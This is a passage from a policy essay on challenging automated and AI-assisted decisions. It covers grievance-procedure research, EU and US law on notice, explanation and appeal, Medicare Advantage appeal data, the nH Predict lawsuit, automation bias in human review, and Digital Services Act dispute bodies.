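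The judges' reasons may not matter much for employers' incentives. If an employer's lawyer reads several opinions in which the judge mentions a complaint procedure without examining it and the employer wins, the lawyer will tell clients to adopt one.

### What happened after companies adopted them

Judges might be right to trust grievance procedures if the procedures reduced discrimination. Dobbin and Kalev tested whether they reduced sexual harassment at 805 private employers between 1971 and 2002. They counted women managers instead of trying to measure harassment itself, because a new procedure can raise the number of reports simply by teaching people to recognize harassment. Harassment often drives women out of their jobs, so a programme that reduces it should leave more women in management, and one that backfires should leave fewer.

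A 2002 survey recorded when each employer had adopted a grievance procedure, training for managers and training for other employees. Dobbin and Kalev matched the answers with the figures on sex, race and job type that large employers send to the government each year. They then compared each workplace before and after adoption, controlling for its other personnel policies and trends in its state and industry.

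On average, grievance procedures did not raise the share of management jobs held by any group of women, and the share fell significantly only for Asian-American women. The results varied with how many managers were already women. In the quarter of workplaces with the fewest women managers (under 6.7%), the shares of black, Hispanic and Asian-American women all fell after the employer adopted a procedure. Where women held more than 37.5% of management jobs, black and Asian-American women had no such losses, and Hispanic women gained. The pattern was reversed for white women, whose share fell in the workplaces with the most women managers, though the fall was only marginally significant. Dobbin and Kalev attribute this fall to a backlash from men who felt threatened.

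The same written procedure had different results depending on who managed the workplace. Dobbin and Kalev attribute the result for minority women to female managers being more likely than male managers to believe a complaint. But the study can't establish that the procedures caused these results, because a company might adopt one after a scandal, and the departures of women who leave over the scandal would then look like an effect of the procedure. Comparing a workplace with its own past controls for its permanent features, but not for a crisis that coincides with the new policy.

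Surveys suggest that complaint procedures could harm the people who use them. Dobbin and Kalev cite a survey of federal workers in which 66% of the women who filed a complaint faced retaliation. Dobbin elsewhere puts the figure at half for all discrimination and harassment complaints, and adds that people who complain end up with worse careers and health than people who experience similar harassment but don't complain. The accused seldom lose their jobs or even get transferred. Confidentiality clauses also keep victims from learning that the same person has harassed others, so each complaint looks like an isolated event.

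A channel like this does more damage than a decorative one, because people who trust it get hurt. The risk probably applies most directly to AI companies' dissent channels, whose users depend on the company for their jobs. A benefits claimant is less exposed, but a driver who appeals an automated penalty still depends on the same company for work.

### Which alternatives did better

The best results in the study came from manager training that treats managers as allies of the victims and teaches them to spot trouble early and step in. In the workplaces with the fewest women managers, the share of white women in management rose by an estimated 16% after the training. In the workplaces with the most women managers, the shares of black, Hispanic and Asian-American women each rose by 14% to 16%. These changes are proportional, so a group with 2% of management jobs would move to about 2.3%.

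Training for ordinary employees usually consisted of a list of forbidden behaviour, and white women's share of management fell after employers introduced it. Neither this training nor the training for managers improved the results of grievance procedures. A company with a bad procedure apparently can't fix it by training managers to be more alert, although that training is worth having for its own sake.

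Other proposals have less evidence behind them. A task force of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the discrimination laws, recommended independent ombudspersons who can hear a complaint in confidence and discuss the person's options. Some start-ups sell online systems that hold a report until someone else names the same harasser, which would make repeated misconduct visible despite the confidentiality clauses. Dobbin lists ombuds offices among the arrangements that "promise" to solve some of the problems, but Dobbin and Kalev's data can't show whether they do.

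### When a symbol gains substance

Employers may also adopt a complaint procedure because they sincerely intend to address complaints, and many surely did. But nobody can identify the sincere employers just by checking who had a procedure, since 98% of the employers in Dobbin and Kalev's study had one by 2002.

A stronger objection is that a procedure created as a gesture may become effective. Workers can quote the employer's written promise, and the person hired to handle complaints may decide to handle them properly. Catherine Albiston, who worked on the 2011 study of judges, discusses this possibility in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019). She leaves open under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective and whether legal reform can limit the effects that Edelman described.

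Committed leaders and outside pressure seem to be partial remedies. Dobbin and Kalev cite research on the US armed forces, where women who thought their unit's leaders were making an honest effort to stop harassment also found the grievance process more effective and reported less harassment. Since the same women supplied both judgements, good experiences may have improved their view of the leaders, but the finding fits the idea that a procedure's effectiveness depends on the people in charge. On outside pressure, Krieger and colleagues report that diversity training and networking programmes do little, whereas agreements that set hiring or promotion goals and hold the employer to them have brought more women and minorities into management.

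*The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination* cites one study which found that most US Postal Service employees were satisfied with its grievance system, and another which found that discrimination lawsuits had a beneficial effect on who employers hired and kept. Satisfaction matters to people who have a dispute, but it isn't evidence that discrimination fell. The article still concludes that spending more on grievance procedures is unlikely to change discrimination outcomes much. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of Edelman's book on workplace compliance, Dobbin calls the compliance system "dysfunctional".

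So symbolic procedures can gain substance, but the examples all involve something an employer can leave out and still have a procedure, such as committed leaders or a target that someone else enforces. A law that rewards employers just for having a procedure gives them no reason to add these things.

### What AI law should give credit for

Much AI law uses similarly vague terms. A statute may require "reasonable care" or "meaningful" human review, and a new profession of AI compliance officers and consultants then has to tell companies what those words mean. If Edelman is right, they will tend to recommend measures that a company can put in place and show to others. Courts may eventually accept those measures as compliance, unless the law requires judges to check whether they work.

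If a statute said that a company using AI to screen tenants has taken reasonable care when it "maintains an appeals process", the company could probably comply by providing an email address. A better statute would let the company rely on its appeals process only if it could show what the process had changed. The company might have to report how many people appealed and won, which errors recurred, and how it changed the screening system as a result. The company should bear this burden because it holds the records, while a rejected tenant usually has only one letter. Working out which figures to require and how companies might distort them is harder, but even crude figures would give a court more information than the existence of an email address.

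Companies build complaint channels partly to protect themselves, so some might not bother if they no longer got credit merely for having one. Tying credit to results keeps most of that incentive and gives companies a reason to make the channels work. A small landlord with four appeals a year can't produce meaningful statistics, so a judge would have to look at how the landlord handled those four.

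Judges already know how to check whether a company follows its own rules. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a case Krieger and colleagues describe, a woman said her employer had refused her a promotion because of her sex. The company said its rule against nepotism barred the promotion because she was married to another employee. The court ruled for her, finding that the promotion wouldn't have broken the rule, that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and that nobody had mentioned it to her until she complained.

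The law should also be careful about penalizing people who never used the channel. A tenant who doesn't appeal because they have heard that nobody reads the appeals is in the same position as the worker in *Grubb*. Before a court holds this against the tenant, the company should have to show that an appeal had a real chance of changing the decision. Audits can also become rituals, so a certificate for a hiring tool's yearly bias audit shouldn't by itself defeat the claim of someone the tool rejected.

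## Finding out about a decision and being able to challenge it

Before a reviewer can rule on a decision, the person affected has to learn that AI played a part in it, get a reason they can dispute, have a right to challenge it, file the challenge and keep pursuing it. Lawmakers have mostly worked on the early steps. Some of the best figures on the later ones come from American health insurance, where patients and their doctors appeal roughly one in nine refusals and win about four in five of those appeals.

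### Learning that AI was involved

Many refusal letters don't mention that software was involved, and a rejected job applicant may not get a letter at all. In the European Union, people whose posts or accounts are restricted online have the most detailed right to be told. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a service that removes a post must tell the user which facts and which rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to seek redress. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this the most developed existing example of a record whose contents are prescribed for each decision.

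The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to tell people about significant decisions that software makes alone. The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that AI only assists, if the system is used for a purpose on the Act's "high-risk" list, which includes hiring, education and access to essential services. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) traces this duty to Article 26 of the Act. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 26, so the duty won't apply to the listed uses until 2 December 2027.

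*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a 2024 memorandum told US federal agencies to provide notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal when they used AI. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out.

Even when agencies have a duty to notify people, those people may be unable to enforce it. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document says it creates no enforceable right. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish an *agency duty*, for which officials answer to their superiors, from an *affected-person right*, which someone can invoke. If a North Carolina agency fails to send the notice, only the agency's superiors can act. New York City's law on hiring tools has a related problem with missing notices.

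### Getting a reason that helps

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page limits this right to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that used the system must provide the explanation, but the article does not oblige it to reconsider the decision.

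It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) said Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The July amendment (published on EUR-Lex) postponed three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the new timetable doesn't mention it, so on a plain reading the right has applied since August.

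However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly puts the right's practical start at 2 December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Someone refused a job today could reasonably demand an explanation under Article 86, but a court might not order one.

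The GDPR has its own right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice clarified it in 2025, after a phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the company that ran the check had to explain how it had used the customer's data to reach the result, in enough detail for the customer to verify and contest it. If a company claims its method is a trade secret, a court or regulator decides what the customer may see. The people in Idaho who faced a secret budget formula had to sue to get such a decision.

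Even a legally adequate explanation may be wrong. Douglas points out that a simple model, such as a decision tree, lets a lender trace each step from income and credit history to the refusal. For a more complex model, the lender has to use a second method to approximate how the model reached its decision, and the approximation may be inaccurate. An applicant who is told that low income caused the refusal may spend weeks gathering payslips when the real cause was an old address.

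*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) concludes that such explanations don't satisfy the right to contest a decision on their own, and that people may need other kinds of evidence. One kind is evidence of *predictive multiplicity*, where models that are equally accurate overall give different answers about the same person. If four of five equally good models would have approved a loan, the applicant has a strong argument that the refusal was arbitrary, even if nobody can explain why the fifth model refused. But probably only the lender can make this comparison.

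### Having a right to challenge

Article 22 of the GDPR contains the best-known right to challenge an automated decision. It generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions when a contract requires the decision, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organization that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

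The word "solely" makes the right easy to avoid, because a company can have an employee approve each recommendation and say that a human decided. The Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. How strongly the lender must draw on it is still disputed, and a person who is refused seldom knows what the employee did.

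The UK loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the change took effect in February 2026. Organizations may now make significant decisions entirely by computer in most cases, although tight limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organizations must still tell people about the decision and let them respond, get human intervention and contest it. Because the UK has largely dropped its ban on these decisions, more now depends on whether people contest them.

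The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their position in October 2026 and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. Article 22 remains unchanged until the two sides agree.

The United States has no general equivalent. Federal law has long required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but most people refused a flat or a job by software have to rely on discrimination law or their state's laws. State law is changing quickly. Gaikwad and colleagues note that the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, and that Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026. California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 that require many businesses to let people opt out of automated technology in significant decisions, with compliance due in January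 2027. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision.

American proposals have tended to favour audits and impact assessments over individual rights. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, including those of private companies. An audit can find that a system is 98% accurate and still leave the other 2% of people without a remedy. Those people often have information the system lacks, such as that a debt belonged to someone else with the same name. Apart from accuracy, people with power over someone's home or income should have to answer to that person.

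Appeals cost money, confident and educated people use them most, and a right to complain makes the victim responsible for finding the error. These problems are a good reason to have audits as well, but a weaker reason to have no appeals, because a person with the wrong debt on file can't wait for next year's audit.

Kaminski and Urban described the right to contest automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR as "barely articulated", because the GDPR doesn't specify what a reviewer must consider or when a challenge should succeed. American law on credit card bills is much more specific. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, the card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and it can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

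### What happens when people can appeal

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. It covers about 33 million people. Its insurers require *prior authorization* for many expensive services, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before the patient is treated. Patients who are refused get a notice and have a legal right to appeal, so they can find out about a decision and challenge it more easily than people affected by most AI decisions.

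According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. That comes to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, while more than 3.6 million refusals were never appealed.

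We can't conclude that four in five of all the refusals were wrong, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case, and KFF notes that some requests may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. But so many refusals went unappealed that even a low error rate matters. If one in ten of those was wrong, about 360,000 people went without care they were owed, nearly as many as won on appeal, and appeals corrected about half of the wrong refusals. If half were wrong, appeals corrected about 17%.

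Appeal outcomes differ widely between insurers. Centene refused 12.3% of requests and reversed 95.5% of the refusals that people appealed. People appealed only 1.6% of refusals by Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, and Kaiser reversed 51% of those. Centene's reversal rate is hard to explain by patients appealing only their strongest cases. When an insurer reverses nearly every refusal that people appeal, either its first decisions are poor or its request forms fail to collect the information it needs, and it could fix either problem without waiting for appeals.

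These figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved, and the government doesn't yet publish them by type of service, so they can't show whether algorithms make insurers refuse more often. A lawsuit against the largest Medicare Advantage insurer may eventually provide better evidence.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict for patients leaving hospital to recover in a skilled nursing facility. In 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued, alleging that UnitedHealth used the program to refuse care that its insurance agreements covered. They also alleged that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, and that UnitedHealth knew that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal.

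According to a STAT investigation described in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. UnitedHealth denies that the program decides anything. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson says the program is a guide to what care a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. This dispute resembles the one over "solely" in Article 22. If an employee formally makes each decision but loses a bonus for departing from the forecast, the program still strongly influences the outcome.

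So far the lawsuit has established very little about what happened. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed because UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. If the documents had mentioned an algorithm, the plaintiffs might have had no case left.

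In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of what the plaintiffs wanted. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires documents on how the nH Predict program works, whether UnitedHealth designed it to replace doctors' judgement, how the company's internal AI review board oversaw it, and how managers evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data and rules. The judge did not decide whether the program makes coverage decisions.

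The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using the company and the program at the same time, the increase can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

The plaintiffs needed more than two years and a federal court to get this information, while someone appealing a single refusal has to do so without it. In August 2026 the case still hadn't reached trial. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the plaintiffs want damages for premiums as well as for care, arguing that everyone in the class overpaid for a plan that didn't provide what it promised. If that argument succeeds, UnitedHealth would owe money to people who never appealed.

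### Why errors can pay

A simple formula shows how losses at each step add up. Let *n* be the share of wrongly refused people who get notice, *f* the share of those who file a challenge and persist to a ruling, and *w* the share of those who win. The share of wrong decisions that appeals correct is then

*r* = *n* × *f* × *w*

Suppose 80% of people who receive a wrong decision get notice of it, 5% of those file and persist, and 80% of those win. Then *r* is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.032, so appeals correct about 3 in 100 wrong decisions. The numbers are illustrative, but the 5% may be realistic for people who have no doctor's office to file for them.

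Now suppose that each wrongful refusal saves the organization an amount *s*. If the person wins an appeal, the organization pays the sum it owed plus a penalty *F*. On average it gains (1 − *r*)*s* from refusals that nobody corrects and loses *rF* on the rest. Error therefore pays until

*F* > *s*(1 − *r*)/*r*

When *r* is 0.032, the penalty has to exceed about 30 times the saving. For example, a company that wrongly refuses 1,000 claims of $1,000 each would lose 32 appeals and keep $968,000. It would break even only if each lost appeal cost an extra $30,250. In many systems there is no penalty, and the organization pays only what it already owed.

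This matters even if nobody refuses claims dishonestly. An insurer that discovers a fault in its software has to pay engineers to fix it, and if the fault saves money, the insurer has a financial reason not to hurry. The formula leaves out lost customers, bad publicity and the cost of handling appeals, all of which make error less profitable. It also leaves out the money an organization saves by delaying, even when it loses.

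A penalty of 30 times the saving would deter only refusals that the company knows are wrong, so it would not scare companies into approving everything. If the company thinks a refusal has an even chance of being right, refusing still saves it money on average until the penalty reaches about 61 times the saving.

### Comparing the remedies

Lawmakers can raise the share of errors corrected instead of relying on enormous penalties. The table starts from the same illustrative figures, with the chance of winning held at 80%.

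| Change | Assumed effect | Wrong decisions corrected | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.2% | 30 times the saving |
| Better notice | Everyone gets notice | 4% | 24 times |
| Payment continues during the appeal | Twice as many people file and persist | 6.4% | 15 times |
| Representative complaints | A group files for half of the people affected, with or without notice | 40% | 1.5 times |
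| Automatic review | Someone reviews every refusal | 80% | A quarter of the saving |

Better notice achieves little on its own, because most people who receive a notice still don't appeal. Lawmakers have put much of their effort into notice and explanation, which are necessary, but more potential appeals are lost at later stages.

Continuing payments during an appeal helps most when someone is about to lose a benefit they already receive. Medicaid recipients who request a hearing in time can generally keep their existing services until the ruling, although the state may try to recover the cost if they lose. A disabled person can then afford to see the appeal through, and the agency no longer gains from delay. Rejected job applicants don't benefit from this protection because they have no payments to continue.

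Representative complaints let one organization argue for many people. The GDPR allows non-profit bodies to complain on behalf of people who authorize them, and countries may let them act without that authorization. A consumer group can afford an expert when no single claimant can, and it may spot a pattern that looks like bad luck in each separate case. But the group still has to find out who was affected, and the company holds the list.

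Automatic review has the largest effect because it doesn't depend on the person requesting it. Medicare Advantage already uses it at the second stage, where an insurer that upholds its own refusal on appeal must send the case to an independent reviewer. Extending this to every first refusal would mean 4.1 million reviews a year, and hurried reviewers wouldn't reverse 80% of the wrong decisions. Automatic review makes more sense for small numbers of very serious decisions, such as ending someone's home care.

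Penalties are also harder to design than the formula suggests. If an insurer decides the first appeal itself and pays a penalty for each refusal it reverses, it has a reason to reverse fewer. If only reversals by an outside reviewer count, the insurer can refuse widely and avoid the penalty by reversing the refusal whenever someone complains. A regulator could avoid both problems by checking a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed, and basing the penalty on the error rate. The insurer would then pay for its errors even when patients couldn't complain. A sample of a few thousand is affordable.

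### Appeals written by AI

AI may do more than any of these laws to get more people to appeal. Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health draft appeal letters for patients, and anyone can ask a chatbot to do the same. A letter that used to take an evening and some knowledge of insurance language now takes a few minutes.

A high success rate is poor evidence that these tools work. About 80% of Medicare Advantage appeals succeed anyway, so a company could truthfully advertise that rate for its customers without having improved anyone's chances. A fair test would compare results for similar refusals with and without the tool. A tool that doesn't improve the letters could still do a lot of good by getting people to send them.

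Making appeals easy could overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose the number of Medicare Advantage appeals doubles while the staff stays the same, and the share that succeed falls from 80% to 50% because reviewers have half as long for each file. If wrongly refused people appeal at the same rate as everyone else, the share of errors corrected still rises, from about 9% to 11.5%. But the people who would have appealed anyway are worse off, and some of them will be the sickest patients with the strongest cases.

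It matters a lot who pays for the reviews. If an insurer has to hire more reviewers, careless refusals cost it more, which is a useful penalty. A public benefits office with a fixed budget can't hire more reviewers, so its claimants wait longer. AI-written letters can also cite medical studies that don't exist, and a reviewer who has caught several of these may start to distrust real studies.

A large number of appeals can show agencies which rules people dispute. Using the appeals this way would be better than adding fees or stricter forms, which may be tempting but would mostly stop the people who already found appealing difficult. If five hundred letters dispute the same rule, an agency can send them to one reviewer as a single question and apply the answer to all five hundred people.

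## Who reviews an appeal, what they can see and what they can order

More appeals do little good if the people who receive them can't correct wrong decisions. To do that, a reviewing body must be independent of whoever made the decision and have access to the record, the competence and time to judge it, and the power to order a remedy.

Suppose a delivery company's software suspends a driver for marking parcels as delivered when they never arrived. The driver says her phone's GPS was faulty that week. If her appeal goes to the manager who chose the software, that manager has a personal reason to believe it. An outside arbitrator doesn't, but may see only a fraud score of 91 out of 100, which doesn't show whether the phone was faulty. The GPS logs won't help if the arbitrator can't read them or has only four minutes for the case. An expert with the logs and enough time may decide that the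 driver is right, but if the expert can only recommend reinstating her, the company can ignore the recommendation.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, arrives at a similar list by asking what leads people to accept a decision as rightful. Abiri wants a neutral reviewer who can see the relevant material, works to public deadlines, and can correct the rule behind a decision as well as the decision itself.

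### How human review becomes approval by default

An organization can easily make its reviewers appear to have enough competence and time, since it can truthfully report that a qualified person signed every decision. That person may still approve almost everything, because they see the AI's answer before forming their own view, have only a few minutes per file, and can agree with one click but have to explain any disagreement in writing.

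Workload alone can limit how many decisions a reviewer overturns. Suppose upholding a decision takes 3 minutes and overturning one takes 20. A reviewer who must decide 60 files in a seven-hour day can overturn at most 14. With 100 files the limit is 7, even if 30 decisions are wrong.

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Both accounts can be true, and an official with a backlog may still find it easier to accept a recommendation than to explain a rejection. Someone could check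 for this by deciding a sample of the accepted cases afresh and counting how often the new decision differs from the recommendation.

In 2022, Ben Green published a survey of 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly couldn't do what the policies asked of them, and that the promise of oversight helped agencies justify using faulty algorithms. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight worked before they relied on it.

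EU law only partly deals with automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary skills. But only developers must help overseers stay aware of automation bias, even though the deployer usually decides how many files each reviewer gets and which choices need a written reason.

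### What experiments have found

In 2023 the European Commission's research centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, and others had advice from one of two AI systems. One system ignored gender and nationality, while the other used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned participants that relying on the second system might lead them to discriminate. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, according to Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

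*BiasLab* (2026) describes another hiring experiment with a similar result. People selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates without AI, but when a race-biased AI advised them, they chose its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, while inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. A real product would probably make fewer errors, which might make people even less alert to them.

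In other studies, people corrected AI well. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that staff who used an algorithm to decide which reports to investigate produced smaller racial and social disparities than staff working alone. The researchers estimated that the algorithm alone would also have produced larger disparities than staff who used it did. In the trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. Cardiologists who used the system usually caught such errors, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall.

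Access to information may explain part of the difference. In the European hiring experiment, the researchers deliberately gave participants only the facts the AI had, which left them little basis for overruling it. A cardiologist, by contrast, can compare the AI's claim with the patient's scan report. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. It adds that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

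None of these experiments involved appeals. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also warns that much of the research uses artificial checking tasks, so the percentages may not apply to a benefits office. The results are still a good reason to doubt that review works merely because a person does it.

### Whether human review adds errors

The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that human review can make decisions worse. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq cites research going back to 1954 which found that adding human review to even a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes. A 2024 trial with 50 doctors, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, also suggests this. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for doctors without it.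 The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Whether review adds errors depends on which cases reach the reviewer. Let *p* be the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *b* the share of right decisions that the reviewer mistakenly reverses. Review reduces errors only if

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly overturns 5% of right ones. If they check 1,000 decisions of which 50 are wrong, they correct 30 and wrongly overturn about 48, so the total number of errors rises. If they check 100 appealed decisions of which 30 are wrong, they correct 18 and wrongly overturn 3 or 4. Review by this person reduces errors only when more than about 8% of the decisions they check are wrong.

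So Huq's objection is strong against having people review every output of an accurate system. It is weaker against appeals, because people with a wrong decision have more reason to appeal, though Huq doubts that this is always so. When exam boards predicted grades during the pandemic, for instance, wealthy parents might have appealed correct low grades, and flawed human reviewers might have raised them. Huq would rather have audits or an ombudsman check the system as a whole.

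One of Huq's examples also shows that human involvement can help a lot when the software is bad. Michigan used the MiDAS system to detect unemployment fraud, and about 85% of the 40,195 claims it flagged on its own between 2013 and 2015 were false alarms. When people worked with the system, the rate was about 44%, which Huq points out is still not much better than flipping a coin.

A reviewer can also decide from the file without seeing the machine's decision, which is called a *blind review*. Someone then compares the two decisions. A blind reviewer makes mistakes too, but doesn't copy the machine's, so a disagreement suggests that the case needs a closer look. The appellant can add information that the machine never had, such as a repair bill for a faulty phone.

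The evidence for blind review is indirect. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read customers' product reviews along with an AI summary. The summary influenced their ratings more when they saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had the same influence in either order. In *Man and machine* (2026), people made predictions of the kind that courts use, then saw an algorithm's advice, and changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. Committing to an answer first may make people harder to sway, so they may resist the machine's correct answers as well as its errors.

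Blind review takes longer, so an agency may have time for it only in serious decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists some less demanding measures, including requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, keeping the workload manageable, and checking a sample of agreements. Requiring reasons either way removes the incentive to agree, but reviewers may paste the same sentence into every file, so the sample checks are also worth having.

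### The advantage of appearing often

A competent reviewer with enough time may still come to favour the deployer. The legal scholar Marc Galanter explained why in "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" (1974), which compared *repeat players*, such as insurers and landlords, with *one-shotters*, who go to court once or twice in their lives.

A repeat player has an advantage even before an unbiased judge. It knows how the forum works, has specialists ready and gets to know the officials. It can risk losing one case to get the best overall result across hundreds. It can also pursue favourable rules instead of individual wins, by settling the cases it might lose and fighting the ones likely to set a useful precedent. A one-shotter who has rent to pay will reasonably take the settlement, which leaves the next person with no ruling to rely on.

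In AI appeals, the deployer is nearly always the repeat player. Our driver appeals once, while the company sees every appeal and learns which arguments work. If the company also selects or pays the arbitrator, it can encourage favourable rulings without asking for them, because the arbitrator has reason to worry that it will stop hiring arbitrators who rule against it. The driver can't offer repeat business and may not know that the same arbitrator rejected the last forty drivers.

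Payment by the deployer does less harm if the appellant chooses the reviewer. The EU's rules for social media disputes work this way.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people two routes, with almost opposite strengths, for challenging a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave up something they reported. They can complain to the platform itself under Article 20 or, under Article 21, go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified.

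| | Internal complaint (Article 20) | Outside dispute body (Article 21) |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | None, since the platform reviews itself | Certified as independent; the user chooses the body |
| **Record** | Everything the platform kept | What the user and the platform send |
| **Competence and time** | Qualified staff must supervise | Expert staff; 65 days on average at the Appeals Centre |
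| **Power** | Can reverse the decision | Can only recommend |
| **Caseload** | 165 million appeals in about two years | 43,000 disputes in a year at the Appeals Centre |
| **Reversal rate** | 30% | 74% where the Appeals Centre saw the content |

The figures for internal complaints come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A 30% reversal rate suggests that platforms don't automatically uphold their own decisions and that their first decisions are often poor, although users probably appeal the worst ones.

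Platforms can have full access to their own records and still not hear the user's side. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that Meta must give people who appeal on Facebook and Instagram a text box to explain themselves and the option to attach up to three files. The Commission made this commitment binding on 30 November 2026, and Meta has four months to comply. Ströbele Romero objects in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026) that wrongful account suspensions remain an unsolved problem.

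Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin is one of nine certified outside bodies. According to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), it received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. It overturned the platform's decision in 74% of the cases where it could review the content, up from 59% in its previous report. These rates aren't directly comparable with the platforms' 30%, because the two kinds of reviewer see different mixes of cases.

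Platforms pay for these disputes and users choose the body, so a body that wants more work has a reason to please users. But in the year to March 2026, the Appeals Centre agreed with the platform in 65% of the account suspensions it could examine and in 69% of the cases where a platform had left up alleged misinformation.

The bigger problem is that Appeals Centre Europe often can't examine the disputed content. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that 72% of its roughly 10,300 decisions that year were *default decisions*, in which the platform didn't send the content within 30 days and the body ruled for the user without seeing it. The reversal rate is 59% without these decisions and 88% if they are counted as wins.

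Default decisions were more common when reviewers couldn't find the content without the platform's help. If a post is still online, reviewers can follow the user's link, and about a third of decisions on those posts were defaults, compared with about two thirds for removed posts. When an account is suspended, the user often can't get at the evidence either. The Appeals Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts and decided fewer than 150 of them after seeing the content.

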